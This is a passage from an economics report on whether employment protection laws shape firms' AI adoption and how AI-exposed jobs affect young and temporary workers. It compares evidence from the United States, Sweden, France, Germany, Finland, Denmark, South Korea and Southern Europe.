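However, protection can also affect which technologies firms choose. Manera and Uccioli (2024), in *Employment Protection and the Direction of Technology Adoption*, studied European reforms between 2000 and 2016 that made temporary workers much easier to hire or let go. Among innovative firms, the share introducing new products rose by 15 percent, while the share specialising in new processes fell by 35 percent. Firms had less interest in processes that cut labour costs once labour became more flexible. This resembles theories of induced automation, in which protection makes replacing workers more attractive. Under strict protection, total AI use could therefore fall even as firms use more of the kinds of AI that replace workers.

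### The trade unions' case

TUAC rejects the OECD's suggestion that strict dismissal law helps explain why continental Europe trails the United States in high technology. It attributes the gap in AI investment to fragmented capital markets, scarce venture capital and America's public funding of research. It adds that countries with very different levels of protection often have similarly low AI investment. These are good reasons why Europe builds less AI, but they have less to do with whether European firms use it, since an insurer in Milan can rent a claims system from an American company.

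TUAC's argument about tenure is more relevant to adoption. Employers and workers have more reason to invest in skills specific to the firm if they expect to stay together. Less secure workers search harder for other jobs, and turnover can hold back technologies that depend on experience and unwritten knowledge. TUAC also cites OECD findings that voluntary job moves raise productivity, but that involuntary moves largely offset the gain.

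Some evidence on AI fits this. Henseke found that among employees whose jobs were exposed to AI, those with more say in workplace decisions were more likely to use it, even compared with others in the same occupation. But countries where employees had more say did not do better overall. Henseke did not test the effect of dismissal law, and an employer can train and consult staff without guaranteeing their jobs. The finding that Spanish employers advertised more training after Spain restricted temporary contracts is closer to TUAC's argument, though it concerns training in general rather than AI training.

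One of TUAC's own examples is hard to reconcile with its claim that weaker employment protection doesn't raise productivity. After Italy weakened protection in firms with more than 15 employees in 2015, an OECD study found that productivity in those firms rose by an average of 1 percent a year over five years. The share of income going to workers fell by up to 0.7 percent over the same period. TUAC uses this to argue that employers kept the gains, which is a serious objection to the reform.

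### How long a delay, and does it save jobs?

Strict dismissal law probably slows the more disruptive uses of AI in some large firms. The evidence that it stops firms from using AI at all is weak. No study here follows AI use before and after a change in dismissal law or compares firms on either side of Italy's 15-employee threshold.

Canton's estimate gives a rough idea of how long the delay might be. The share of EU firms using AI rose from 8 percent in 2023 to 20 percent in 2025, or six percentage points a year. At that pace, the estimated gap of 9.5 percentage points for each point on the OECD's score equals about 19 months of progress. If the digital security result means that dismissal law does not cause the gap, the law causes no delay. A reasonable range is therefore from no delay to about a year and a half for each point on the score. However, the calculation mixes two surveys, and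 the pace of adoption may change.

A delay of that length would not necessarily save any jobs. Suppose the office with twenty surplus clerks buys its AI system 19 months later than it otherwise would. If it replaces everyone who leaves in the meantime, it still has twenty surplus clerks when the system arrives, although they have earned 19 more months of pay and some may have used the time to retrain.

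If the managers know the system is coming, they may fill vacancies with workers on fixed-term contracts. With five people leaving each year, temporary workers would hold about eight of the surplus posts by the time the firm buys the system. The firm would dismiss fewer insiders but cut the same number of posts. The delay could also make the eventual cut larger, because AI may be able to do more of the work by then.

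Firms that never adopt AI can protect jobs for longer, but only if they keep their customers. In Canton's model, new firms also spread the technology, so a protected incumbent may lose business to a start-up that never hired clerks. Even without such a rival, a firm that delays may miss out on productivity gains. *From the firm- to the application-level* (2026), a paper on how researchers measure AI use, lists a study of European and American firms in which adoption raised labour productivity by about 4 percent, mainly in large firms.

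So far, AI has caused little industry-wide job displacement that employment protection could have postponed. Bick and colleagues found no clear link between an industry's AI use and its employment in either Europe or the United States. In the survey of senior executives, more than 90 percent of firms reported no material effect from AI on employment or productivity.

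## Who loses to AI where the law protects workers little?

Industry totals can hide losses within a small group of workers. In the United States, that group appears to be people in their early twenties whose jobs are exposed to AI. American employers generally don't owe notice or severance pay when they dismiss someone, so the country is a natural comparison for Europe. If young Americans lose work while their older colleagues keep theirs, something other than dismissal law can cause that gap.

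### A gap among the youngest workers

*Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses records from the payroll company ADP to follow a fixed set of firms from January 2021 to June 2026. The records cover 3.5 to 5 million full-time American workers in any month. The paper sorts occupations into five groups by AI exposure. Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11 percent in the two most exposed groups and grew by about 10 percent in the other three.

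For every 100 young workers in exposed jobs at the start, there were 89 at the end. There would have been 110 if their number had kept pace. The shortfall was 19 percent, up from 15 percent in July 2025.

Experienced workers show no comparable gap. Employment of people aged 35 to 49 in the two most exposed groups grew by about 10 percent, much as it did in other jobs. Workers aged 22 to 25 make up less than a tenth of the sample, so their losses barely affect the totals. Across all ages, employment in the most exposed group rose by about 4 percent, compared with 6 percent overall.

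The gap opened because employers hired fewer young people. Workers of all ages have left their jobs less often since 2022, and the drop among young people was no smaller in highly exposed occupations than in those with little exposure. Base pay changed little with exposure, although the records leave out bonuses and overtime.

Part of this is arithmetic, because roughly nine in ten of the people who were 22 to 25 in November 2022 had left that age band by June 2026, and employers had to keep hiring just to hold the number of workers that age steady. The number of 45-year-olds they employ depends much more on existing staff. A general slowdown in hiring would hit the youngest group hardest even if AI played no part. It would also hit exposed jobs harder, because more people enter those jobs after university, at 22 or later. But Brynjolfsson and colleagues find a similar gap in jobs that don't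 require a degree and among people aged 18 to 21, where this explanation is weaker.

The type of AI use seems to matter too. The study used data on conversations with Claude to separate occupations where people mostly hand tasks over to the AI from those where they mostly work with it. A one standard deviation increase in handing tasks over was associated with about 10 percent lower employment growth for workers aged 22 to 25, and less than 1 percent lower growth for those over 40. Working with the AI was associated with about 2 percent higher growth for workers aged 41 to 49.

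### How large is the gap?

Brynjolfsson and colleagues describe their findings as early indicators, not estimates of what AI caused, and several of their own checks shrink the gap or make it harder to interpret.

The most serious concern is the sample. Between 2022 and 2024, young people's employment in the most exposed occupations fell 13 percentage points behind the least exposed in the ADP records. In the American Community Survey, a large national survey, the gap was only 2 points and not statistically distinguishable from zero. The two sources agree closely for professional, information and financial services, with gaps of 23 and 21 points. They disagree most in education, health and public administration, where the survey shows young people in exposed jobs doing better than others. Changes in how the Census Bureau weights the survey may explain some of the disagreement. But ADP's clients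 are also larger than average, and some young people may have found work at small or new firms outside the sample.

Controlling for education also changes the result. In a longer-running sample, the gap between the most and least exposed occupations falls from 18 points to 9 after controlling for each occupation's share of graduates. The lower figure is better if the pandemic damaged students' skills or if demand for graduates fell for reasons unrelated to AI. But if AI mainly replaces the kind of knowledge that universities teach, controlling for education removes part of AI's effect from the estimate.

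The gap also began to change before ChatGPT's release. Young people's employment in exposed jobs rose by about 13 points relative to other jobs early in the pandemic, then fell by about 30. That fall erased the earlier gain and went about 17 points further, leaving relative employment well below its level in 2018 and 2019. The decline continued after interest rates had peaked.

*You're (not) Hired* (Tucker, 2026) also finds a decline, though a smaller one, in government records that link workers to employers. Within states, employment of people aged 22 to 24 fell by 12 percent over ten quarters in the most exposed fifth of industries, while it held steady in less exposed ones. Tucker estimates that monetary policy changes could explain up to a quarter of the relative decline, and also finds that some trends shifted at the start of the pandemic.

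### Firms that adopt AI

Hosseini and Lichtinger (2025), in *Generative AI as Seniority-Biased Technological Change*, looked at which firms had adopted generative AI, not just which occupations were exposed to it. They searched nearly 200 million American job advertisements for roles that involved building generative AI into the firm's work, and counted a firm as an adopter if it had advertised at least one. They found 10,433 adopters among about 281,000 firms. They then used LinkedIn profiles to track junior and senior staff at each firm.

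Junior employment at firms that adopted AI and at other firms moved in parallel from 2015 to 2022. It then fell at adopters, by about 9 percent relative to other firms within six quarters, while senior employment continued on its previous path. The drop in junior jobs was concentrated in occupations exposed to AI.

Here too, the change came through hiring. Relative to other firms, adopters' junior hiring fell by about four workers per quarter, and their junior departures fell by about one. Hosseini and Lichtinger call the fall in hiring an 80 percent reduction, but they divide it by the average for all firms. Adopters are about five times as large as other firms and hired about 30 people per quarter, roughly half of them juniors. As a share of adopters' own junior hiring, the fall is closer to a quarter.

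The decline began in early 2023, before most firms could have automated much. Hosseini and Lichtinger suggest that firms acted on what they expected AI to do. In their model, a firm hires until the last worker's output is worth

w + c + βφ

where w is the worker's pay, c is the cost of hiring and φ is the cost of a dismissal that the firm expects to make later. The factor β is slightly below 1, because a later cost weighs less than one today. Suppose a junior analyst earns 50,000 dollars and costs 5,000 to recruit. If the firm expects to keep the analyst, output worth 55,000 is enough. If it expects to dismiss the analyst next year at a cost of 10,000, and β is 0.95, the analyst must produce 64,500.

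The dismissal cost in this calculation need not come from the law. Large American companies report spending about seven months' pay on each job they cut, although the law requires little. Stricter law would raise φ and, in this model, reduce hiring further. The model also implies that some of the lost hiring could return if firms overestimated what AI would soon do. Hosseini and Lichtinger cannot test their explanation directly, and they miss firms whose staff use AI but which recruit no specialists.

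Some employers appear to have relied on attrition. Tucker finds that when ChatGPT appeared, hiring to replace people who had left dropped abruptly for young workers compared with older workers in the same industries. By early 2025 the hiring rate had largely recovered, but only because the workforce had shrunk. A firm that goes from hiring 10 people a year for a staff of 100 to hiring 9 for a staff of 90 has the same hiring rate but hires one fewer person a year.

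Employers also changed the jobs they still advertised. *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand* (Wang, Wei and Wang, 2026) analysed 9.4 million American job advertisements and found that the work they described became less exposed to AI. From the third quarter of 2023, about half of the decline in exposure came from employers advertising fewer exposed jobs, and about two-fifths from removing exposed tasks from the jobs that remained. The first change dominated for senior posts, while junior posts changed in both ways. A young applicant may therefore find fewer openings, with different work in them.

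How much of the youth gap is due to reduced hiring depends partly on how one counts people who start and leave a job within the same quarter. Meng and Chen (2026), in *Young Workers in Jobs Exposed to Generative Artificial Intelligence*, point out that each of them is both a hire and an exit. Exits explain about four-fifths of the relative loss of young workers in exposed industries if these short stays are included, but lower hiring explains about three-fifths if they are left out. Neither split is precise, and the net loss is the same. The data cannot show whether the people who missed out were looking for a first job or had already had one.

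### Could remote work be the cause?

Many of the jobs that AI can help with can also be done from home. Lambert and Schindler (2026), in *The Broken Ladder*, ranked occupations on both measures and found a correlation of 0.77, where 1 would mean identical rankings. Software developers and accountants are near the top of both lists, and electricians and janitors are near the bottom. Researchers who look only at AI exposure could therefore mistake the effects of remote work for those of AI.

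Beginners are harder to supervise and teach at a distance, so remote work could lead managers to prefer people who already know the job. Lambert and Schindler tested this with 243 million new hires and 407 million job advertisements from the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada and Australia. They compared 2023–2025 with the years before the pandemic, estimating the effects of remote work and AI first separately and then together.

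| Change in the junior share of new hires for one standard deviation more exposure (percentage points) | Estimated separately | Estimated together |
|---|---|---|
| Remote work, comparing occupations within states | −1.69 | −1.42 |
| AI, comparing occupations within states | −1.34 | −0.41 |
| Remote work, comparing firms | −1.88 | −1.57 |
| AI, comparing firms | −1.59 | −0.45 |

Remote work keeps most of its effect, while about 70 percent of the apparent effect of AI disappears. Among firms with similar jobs, those that advertised remote or hybrid jobs in 2021 and 2022 also later hired relatively fewer juniors. That is stronger evidence than an exposure score, and Lambert and Schindler have no equivalent measure of actual AI use. They do not rule out large effects of AI on the labour market, and their data end in 2025.

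Brynjolfsson and colleagues obtained the remote-work data and reached a different conclusion. In their payroll records, accounting for remote work reduces the gap for the youngest workers only from 18 to 15 points. Young people also lost ground in AI-exposed jobs that are hard to do from home, such as bank teller and receptionist jobs. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues copied Lambert and Schindler's method as closely as they could, AI exposure still predicted a falling junior share of new hires. But they defined juniors by age, while Lambert and Schindler used a classification based mainly on job titles and work histories.

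Comparing firms that adopt AI with firms that don't may not separate the effect of AI from that of remote work either. Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite research in which firms that had moved to remote work were later more likely to adopt generative AI. The adopters in Hosseini and Lichtinger's study may therefore have had more remote staff to begin with. But junior employment at those adopters kept pace with other firms' through 2022, more than two years after offices first emptied. Remote work could explain that timing only if it affected hiring after a long delay, which is possible if firms at first expected everyone to return.

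### The same gap after earlier recessions

Meng and Chen applied today's classification of industries exposed to AI to the recessions of 2001 and 2008–09 and their aftermaths, before generative AI existed. They compared workers aged 22 to 24 with those aged 35 to 44 in the 21 states with records for all three periods. The table converts their results from logarithms to percentages.

| Change in employment | 2000 to early 2004 | 2007 to early 2011 | 2021–22 to late 2025 |
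|---|---|---|---|
| Young workers, exposed industries | −10% | −23% | −13% |
| Young workers, other industries | +6% | −9% | +9% |
| Older workers, exposed industries | −7% | −7% | +2% |
| Older workers, other industries | −6% | −10% | +7% |
| Youth gap | −15% | −18% | −16% |

The youth gap in the last row is how far young workers in exposed industries fell behind young workers elsewhere, minus the same difference for older workers. It is about as large in all three periods, so such a gap can arise in these industries without AI.

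In both earlier periods, older workers in exposed industries lost jobs too. This time their employment appears to have grown slightly, although the growth could be zero. The recent gap also appeared without a recession, and it is well outside the range Meng and Chen found in other periods without one. But when they shuffled the exposure labels among industries within the same broad sector, about 12 percent of the shuffles produced a gap at least as large. A shock to whole sectors, such as a slump in business services, could therefore be responsible.

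Household survey data add to the uncertainty. The Current Population Survey shows almost no youth gap until mid-2025. From July 2025 to September 2026 the gap averaged about 12 percent, mostly because young people's employment grew in other occupations and stayed flat in those exposed to AI. When Meng and Chen gave each occupation in each state equal weight, the gap shrank to 2 percent and could have been zero.

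In each of the three periods, young Americans in these industries lost more ground than their older colleagues, under rules that let employers dismiss either group cheaply. Whether AI, remote work or the business cycle caused this matters less for understanding the role of dismissal law.

### Right-to-work states and unions

Comparing American states doesn't settle whether worker protection widens the gap. Meng and Chen found a youth gap of about 16 percent in states with right-to-work laws, which ban agreements that require employees to pay union fees, and 15 percent in the others. Given the margin of error, the true difference could be as large as about 6 percent in either direction.

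This comparison is weak evidence about employment protection. Despite their name, right-to-work laws affect how unions raise money, and employers in right-to-work states can dismiss people on much the same terms as employers elsewhere. One would therefore expect similar gaps whether dismissal law matters a great deal or not at all.

Meng and Chen did find a larger youth gap where union membership was higher. They divided each state's workforce into broad industries. The gap was about 20 percent in those with above-average membership before the changes they studied, and 15 percent in those with below-average membership. A seniority rule that protects the longest-serving staff could have this effect, but so could many other differences between industries and states, such as those between telecommunications in New York and finance in Texas.

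There are good reasons to be cautious about this result. The two halves were split at a membership rate of only 4.9 percent, so many of the "more unionised" workplaces probably had few union members. Meng and Chen also added the comparison after they knew their main results, and they do not treat it as evidence that unions caused the wider gap. In the German robot study, by contrast, young people lost fewer factory jobs where unions were stronger.

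### What protects experienced Americans?

American employers generally did not respond to AI by dismissing experienced workers, even though those workers usually cost more. One likely reason is that experienced workers have knowledge that is hard to write down. Brynjolfsson and colleagues scored occupations on how much they rely on formal teaching and on practice. Employment of mid-career and senior workers grew faster in occupations that rely more on practice, even after controlling for education. Employment of young workers grew more slowly in occupations that rely more on formal teaching, but that link is no longer significant after controlling for education.

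This fits Lindbeck and Snower's point that turnover costs can protect insiders even without legal protection. Employers may also prefer a hiring freeze because dismissals damage morale.

In occupations where fewer than 30 percent of workers have a degree, the gap between exposed and less exposed jobs extends to people up to the age of 30. Brynjolfsson and colleagues take this as a sign that experience protects workers without degrees less than those with degrees. Perhaps this is because a receptionist's experience is easier to replace than an engineer's.

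Some of the oldest workers may be losing protection as well. The Center for Retirement Research at Boston College, in *Are the Careers of Older Workers Being Cut Short by AI?*, reports that exits by workers aged 55 and over rose in highly exposed jobs, such as programming and accounting, after ChatGPT's release. Many of these jobs still have lower exit rates than less exposed ones, which tend to be more physical. People near retirement can leave by choice, so more exits need not mean more dismissals. A study of employment totals could miss such a rise if firms hired other older workers at the same time.

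### Freelancers

Freelancers lack even the protection that an ordinary American employee has. A client who stops ordering translations pays no severance, has no replacement to train, and may never have decided to end the arrangement. Reviewing earlier research, Wang and colleagues report that studies of online labour markets, including one by Hui and colleagues from 2024, generally find lower demand or earnings in freelance work that is easy to automate, such as writing and translation.

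A freelance translator whose orders fall by half is still working, so a count of active freelancers would not show the loss. In the ADP records, by contrast, employers adjusted the number of young staff and left base pay largely alone. Comparing freelancers with employees fairly therefore requires data on freelancers' earnings as well as their numbers.

Good reviews are the closest thing a freelancer has to seniority, but they probably offer weaker protection. They help a translator compete with other translators, but they don't make it expensive for a client to switch to software, because the client loses little knowledge of its own business when the translator leaves. An established freelancer with hundreds of good reviews may therefore be as much of an outsider as a newcomer when competing with AI.

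Freelancers' losses may stem partly from the kind of work they do, rather than from their lack of legal protection. Online clients tend to buy self-contained tasks that they can describe in a few paragraphs, and generative AI is good at such tasks. An employee who did only this kind of work might be just as vulnerable. To isolate the effect of the contract, researchers would need to compare freelancers and employees who do the same work.

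### Is dismissal law needed to explain a youth gap?

The American evidence shows that employers can shift losses onto newcomers even without strict dismissal laws, so a youth gap in Spain or Italy does not by itself show that regulation caused it.

The American evidence also does not rule out an effect of dismissal law, because strict law could widen a gap that would exist anyway. Suppose young workers in exposed jobs fell 16 percent behind in the United States and 22 percent behind in a country with strict protection. Only the extra 6 points could reflect the law's effect, and even those might come from differences in schooling, remote work or the business cycle. If the gap in the other country were also 16 percent, the law might have had no effect, or slower AI adoption there might have hidden it.

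## Does AI hit young and temporary workers harder where the law protects incumbents?

Young people in AI-exposed jobs have lost ground in Sweden, France and Germany, where established staff are expensive to dismiss. The same has happened in the United States, where dismissal is cheap, but researchers in Finland have found no such loss. Protection alone therefore doesn't determine whether young workers lose ground. It is harder to tell whether protection makes the outcome worse for outsiders, because the national studies measure different things and hardly any of them look at contract type.

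### Sweden's last-in-first-out rule

Swedish law normally requires an employer that cuts jobs to lay off the most recent hires first, provided that those who stay can do the remaining work. Employers and unions can agree on a different order, and since October 2022 any employer has been able to exempt three people it wants to keep. If an insurance office needed one fewer claims handler, it would usually lay off the newcomer and keep the fifteen-year veteran, even if both had open-ended contracts.

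*Same Storm, Different Boats* (Lodefalk, Löthman and colleagues, 2026) uses the monthly declarations that Swedish employers make to the tax authority, which cover every employee in the country. It ranks occupations by exposure to generative AI and compares the top quarter with the rest at the same employer in the same month. A company-wide hiring freeze can't produce the result, because it would affect both groups. The table shows how employment in the most exposed jobs changed relative to other jobs, in percent.

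| Age | Average since ChatGPT | By the first half of 2025 | Change if the 2019–2021 trend had continued |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22–25 | −1.0 | −5.5 | +0.4 |
| 26–30 | 0.0 | −4.9 | +0.7 |
| 31–34 | +0.8 | −1.3 | +1.0 |
| 35–40 | +0.3 | −0.9 | +0.7 |
| 41–49 | +0.2 | −0.4 | +1.3 |
| Over 50 | +1.0 | +1.3 | +1.9 |

The last column matters because exposed and less exposed jobs should have moved in parallel before ChatGPT, and a statistical test rejects this for all six age groups. Lodefalk and colleagues reply that with 11 to 30 million observations per group, such a test will pick up trivial differences. They also point out that the earlier trend for young workers was slightly upward, so it can't explain a fall. This is a fair defence of the result for the young, but not of the gain for the over-50s, which is smaller than their earlier trend would have produced without AI. Lodefalk and colleagues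 themselves advise caution about that gain.

For workers aged 22 to 25, the estimates stay close to zero through 2023, then drop to −2.9 percent in early 2024 and −5.5 percent a year later. Lodefalk and colleagues think this delay matches the time it took firms to start using AI tools.

The timing also coincides with a gap in the records. The study's occupation codes end in 2023, so from January 2024 each worker keeps the last code on file. Someone who waited tables as a student in 2023 and joined a software company in 2024, aged 24, is recorded as a waiter employed by a software company. This makes it look as if young developers are disappearing from exposed jobs, when they are being counted in less exposed ones.

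Lodefalk and colleagues write that outdated codes of this kind would make the age gap look smaller. They seem more likely to make it look larger, because the error would begin in early 2024 and be greatest at the ages when people finish their studies, and the decline appears at the same time and ages. The study also excludes workers with no code, whose share rose from about 10 percent in 2023 to 20 percent in 2025. Lodefalk and colleagues acknowledge that missing codes explain part of the raw 44 percent fall since October 2022 in the number of 22-to-25-year-olds in the most exposed jobs. Young Swedes may still have lost work, but the 5.5 percent figure is uncertain until someone repeats the analysis with newer codes.

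In a later article, Lodefalk and colleagues report that the decline among young workers came almost entirely through hiring. Departures, including both quits and layoffs, changed only about a quarter as much. Outdated codes could also produce this pattern by hiding hires into exposed jobs. If the pattern is real, the last-in-first-out rule can have directly caused at most about a fifth of the change, because it applies only to departures.

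The seniority rule may still keep newcomers out indirectly. Workers in Sweden lose their seniority when they change employer, so a veteran who worries about AI has a good reason to stay put. If fewer people move, fewer vacancies would open for newcomers. The working paper says the seniority law could partly explain the age gap, as could students choosing different subjects because they expect AI to matter. It can't separate these explanations from the effect of AI itself, because every Swedish employer in the data is subject to the same law.

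Young women seem to have lost more work than young men. Averaged over the period since ChatGPT's release, young women's employment in exposed jobs fell by about 1.6 percent, compared with 0.7 percent for young men. Part of the difference comes from the jobs women hold. Payroll administrators, for example, are among the most exposed workers in Sweden, and 82 percent of them are women.

### France: fewer hires and fewer departures

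The French evidence comes closer to the distinction between insiders and outsiders because it counts hires into open-ended jobs and endings of such jobs. It comes from *Generative AI*, a post by Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues that the Banque de France published in October 2026. According to Le Monde Informatique's *IA générative*, the study covers January 2019 to March 2026 and combines administrative records with a central bank survey of firms' AI use. A language model rated how well AI could do each occupation's tasks, taking into account the expertise, physical presence and human contact they require. Translators, journalists and word-processing operators were among the most exposed.

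| Open-ended contracts, ages 21–29, change since November 2022 | Most exposed occupations | Least exposed occupations |
|---|---|---|
| Hires | −28% | −7.5% |
| Endings | −23% | −6% |

The hiring gap of about 21 points amounts to roughly 75,000 fewer hires of young people on open-ended contracts each year in the most exposed occupations. Journal du Net's *Les embauches en CDI des jeunes actifs reculent dans les métiers exposés* (2026) reports that the gap shrinks with age.

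These figures show a fall in job turnover much more clearly than they show how many jobs young people have lost. Suppose an exposed occupation had 100 open-ended hires and 100 endings a year among the young. After the change it would have 72 hires and 77 endings, so its young workforce would shrink by 5 a year. In the least exposed occupations, the loss would be 1.5. The difference is 3.5 jobs for every 100 initial hires. If endings had started at 80, since young workers tend to enter jobs more often than they leave them, the difference would be about 7. In both cases, fewer departures offset most of the 21-hire gap between the two groups.

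Bergeaud and colleagues also found no significant difference in total employment between firms that use AI intensively and other firms. This is consistent with firms adjusting through attrition, but also with AI having changed little so far.

In a frozen job market, people with open-ended jobs are secure but find it harder to move. There are also fewer openings, both open-ended and temporary, for people outside, because a firm that isn't growing hires mainly when someone leaves. It isn't clear whether hiring or departures fell first. AI may have led firms to stop replacing leavers, or nervous employees may have stopped leaving. New hires also leave more often than long-serving staff, so if firms hire fewer people one year, fewer jobs will end the next.

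The starting point of November 2022 also matters. If exposed occupations were hiring unusually fast then, as American technology firms were after the pandemic, part of the fall is a return to normal.

The French results leave out fixed-term hiring, a serious omission in a dual labour market. Suppose a publisher used to hire 100 young people a year on open-ended contracts and now hires 72. If it hires the other 28 for six months at a time, young people still get jobs, but as outsiders. That would fit well with Blanchard and Landier's model of partial reform, and with the idea that firms use short contracts for work they expect software to take over. If fixed-term hiring has fallen too, young people are being shut out altogether. The two cases call for different policies, but figures on open-ended contracts can't distinguish them.

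### Germany: an entry problem in a weak economy

German employers who make people redundant generally have to consider length of service, age, dependants and disability, which tends to favour older staff. In November 2026 the research institute ifo launched an indicator that compares employment and hiring by age across 140 occupations. ifo Institut's *Frühindikator zeigt starke Wirkung von KI auf Berufschancen von Einsteigern* ("Early indicator shows strong effect of AI on entrants' job prospects", 2026) reports falling employment of young entrants in occupations highly exposed to AI and stable employment overall.

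A month earlier, the IAB, the research institute of Germany's Federal Employment Agency, had reached a less alarming conclusion on the same issue. Its *KI bisher kein Jobkiller, aber Berufseinsteiger zunehmend betroffen* (2026) compares full-time employment since 2022 in occupations more and less exposed to AI.

| Age | Change in exposed occupations relative to less exposed ones (percentage points) |
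|---|---|
| 20–29 | −1.2 |
| 30–39 | Almost +6 |
| 40–64 | About +5 |

The link between exposure to AI and employment among people in their twenties has strengthened over time but is not statistically significant. The IAB's researchers blame mainly the weak economy and conclude that AI has played a fairly minor part. Between 2022 and 2025, young people's employment fell by 4.2 percent in occupations tied to struggling sectors.

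The same table also supports a less reassuring reading. Exposed occupations did well for everyone over 30, so one might have expected people in their twenties to share in that growth, but they fell about seven points behind people in their thirties. Ageing could explain some of this gap. If exposed occupations took on many graduates around 2020, those graduates have since turned 30 and are now counted in the older group. We can't tell from the IAB's figures how much of the gap this explains, but −1.2 probably understates what young Germans missed.

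The warning signs in the IAB study were in manufacturing and in occupations that don't usually require a degree. This fits German research by Storm and colleagues, which Lodefalk and colleagues summarize as finding that experts gained from AI exposure and non-experts lost. It fits less well with the common picture of AI leaving graduates unemployed.

German employers rarely cite AI as a reason for not hiring entrants. In *Jeder dritte Personalverantwortliche stellt aktuell keine Berufseinsteigenden mehr ein* (2026), an ifo Institut survey with the job site Stepstone, 29 percent of German HR managers said they were currently hiring no entrants. Only 4 percent of those gave AI and automation as a reason, or about 1 percent of all the managers surveyed. Some managers may not know that a vacancy never opened because a team with AI tools could manage without it. But if AI were the main influence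 on youth hiring, more managers would probably have mentioned it.

### Finland and Denmark

Finland fits least well with the view that AI harms young workers everywhere. Kauhanen and Rouvinen studied it using a register of the whole population's incomes and the same within-firm method that Brynjolfsson and colleagues had applied to American payrolls. According to Lodefalk and colleagues, Kauhanen and Rouvinen found no displacement of young workers, and early-career employment in the jobs more exposed to AI had, if anything, risen slightly.

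The seniority rule may not explain why Sweden differs from Finland, which has no general last-in-first-out law. The United States has no such law either, yet young Americans have lost ground. Low use of AI is also unlikely to explain the difference, because Finnish firms were slightly more likely than Swedish ones to use AI in Eurostat's 2025 survey. Lodefalk and colleagues reweighted the Swedish data to match Finland's mix of industries and occupations and switched to the exposure measure that the Finnish researchers prefer, but the Swedish decline barely changed. They suggest that vocational training may steer young Finns towards less exposed first jobs, or that employers in the two countries may hire differently.

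But reweighting would not fix outdated occupation codes. If outdated codes account for much of the Swedish decline, the two countries may differ less than they seem to.

Humlum and Vestergaard also report a null result, for Denmark. They linked surveys on the use of AI chatbots in 11 exposed occupations to official records and found no effect on workers' earnings or hours. Danish employers can dismiss people easily, so they could have cut staff cheaply if AI had made them redundant. The result is therefore useful evidence about people who already had jobs. It is little guide to what happens to people trying to get one, who lost out in the German robot studies while incumbents did reasonably well. The Danish result therefore doesn't contradict the Swedish or French findings, which are about entry.

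### South Korea

South Korea's labor market is divided differently from Southern Europe's. Regular employees of large companies have secure, well-paid jobs. People on non-regular contracts or at small firms have much less security and much lower pay, and relatively few of them move into regular jobs at large companies.

In October 2025 the Bank of Korea reported that people aged 15 to 29 held 211,000 fewer jobs than three years earlier, with 208,000 of the losses in industries highly exposed to AI. People in their fifties gained 209,000 jobs, 146,000 of them in the same industries. The bank's economists suggested that AI replaces the codified knowledge of beginners more easily than the experience of senior staff, an argument Hosseini and Lichtinger had made about American firms.

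The contrast between the age groups is larger than in any European study, but these are raw counts. South Korea's young population is shrinking quickly and its older population is growing, which alone would shift jobs from younger to older workers. That wouldn't explain why nearly all the youth losses fell in exposed industries, though a slump in technology and publishing might. The counts also don't show whether the jobs young Koreans lost were regular or non-regular.

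### The gap in Southern Europe

Spain, Italy and Portugal have the best evidence on temporary work, but their evidence on AI is some of the weakest. There appears to be no estimate for any of the three of how generative AI has affected employment by both age and contract type.

Older evidence is mildly encouraging. Albanesi and colleagues studied 16 European countries from 2011 to 2019 and found that occupations exposed to AI increased their share of employment, particularly those with many young and highly educated workers. But that was before generative AI, when the relevant software mostly recognised images and made predictions. In the Italian study by Battisti and colleagues, young people at automating firms did well, but the study ended in mid-2023 and did not cover generative AI either.

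Anyone who fills the gap will have to separate the effects of AI from those of labor reforms introduced at about the same time. Spain's restrictions on temporary contracts took full effect in April 2022, seven months before ChatGPT appeared, and Portugal's reform followed in April 2023. The share of young Spaniards who start on a temporary contract has since roughly halved. A simple before-and-after comparison would show temporary jobs disappearing from exposed occupations, which could be mistaken for an effect of AI. Many of those jobs still exist under open-ended contracts that don't last much longer than the temporary ones did.

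For the same reason, contract type may be a poor guide to who is exposed in Spain now. During the pandemic, time in the job already mattered more than contract type in deciding which Spanish workers the job-retention scheme covered. A study of AI should therefore record workers' time with their employer as well as their contract type.

Losses may also not have happened yet. Italians spend a much smaller share of their working time using AI than Americans do, less than a third as much, so a small effect in Italy today would not mean that protection had spared young Italians.

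### Did the trouble start before AI?

The OECD's 2026 view that young people's difficulties predate generative AI rests on unemployment rates. Swedish job advertisements allow a more precise test, because Sweden's central bank started raising interest rates in April 2022, seven months before ChatGPT's release. The fall in vacancies should have begun that spring if higher interest rates caused it, or that winter if AI did.

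Lodefalk and colleagues applied this test to 4.6 million job advertisements. Vacancies in the most exposed occupations fell about 12 percent further than others after the rate rise. They fell about another 6 percent after ChatGPT's release, but that fall could be due to chance. With Eloundou and colleagues' exposure score, more of the decline comes after ChatGPT, so the result depends partly on how exposure is measured.

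The advertisements also bear on the American dispute about remote work. In Swedish occupations that people can do from home, exposure to AI made no difference to vacancies after ChatGPT. Among occupations that people can't do from home, the exposed ones lost about 21 percent more vacancies than the others. If remote work rather than AI were the cause, one would expect the opposite. But the American dispute is about beginners and veterans, and the advertisements don't show which of them employers wanted.

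The gap's earlier start doesn't rule out AI as a cause. High interest rates can explain why firms stopped hiring in 2022, but they become a weaker explanation each year the gap keeps widening. In Germany, the link between AI exposure and young people's employment was still strengthening in the most recent data.

### Why these results can't rank countries by protection

| Country | Protection of incumbents | Data | Result | Main weakness |
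|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sweden | Strong, with last-in-first-out | All employees, 2019–2025 | Ages 22–25 down 5.5% in exposed jobs, over-50s up 1.3% | Occupation codes stop in 2023 |
| France | Strong | Open-ended hires and endings, 2019–2026 | Young hires down 28% in the most exposed jobs, 7.5% in the least | No results for fixed-term hires |
| Germany (IAB) | Strong, favours long service | Full-time employment since 2022 | Ages 20–29 down 1.2 points more in exposed jobs, not significant | Overlaps with a long slump |
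| Finland | Moderate, no general seniority rule | Income register, whole population | No loss for young workers | Nobody knows why it differs from Sweden |
| Denmark | Weak, with generous benefits | Official records and surveys of AI use | No effect on earnings or hours | Misses people whom firms never hired |
| South Korea | Strong for regular staff at large firms | Job counts, 2022–2025 | Almost all lost youth jobs were in exposed industries | No adjustment for population or the economy |
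| Spain, Italy, Portugal | Strong for open-ended jobs | No comparable data | Unknown | No estimate by age and contract |

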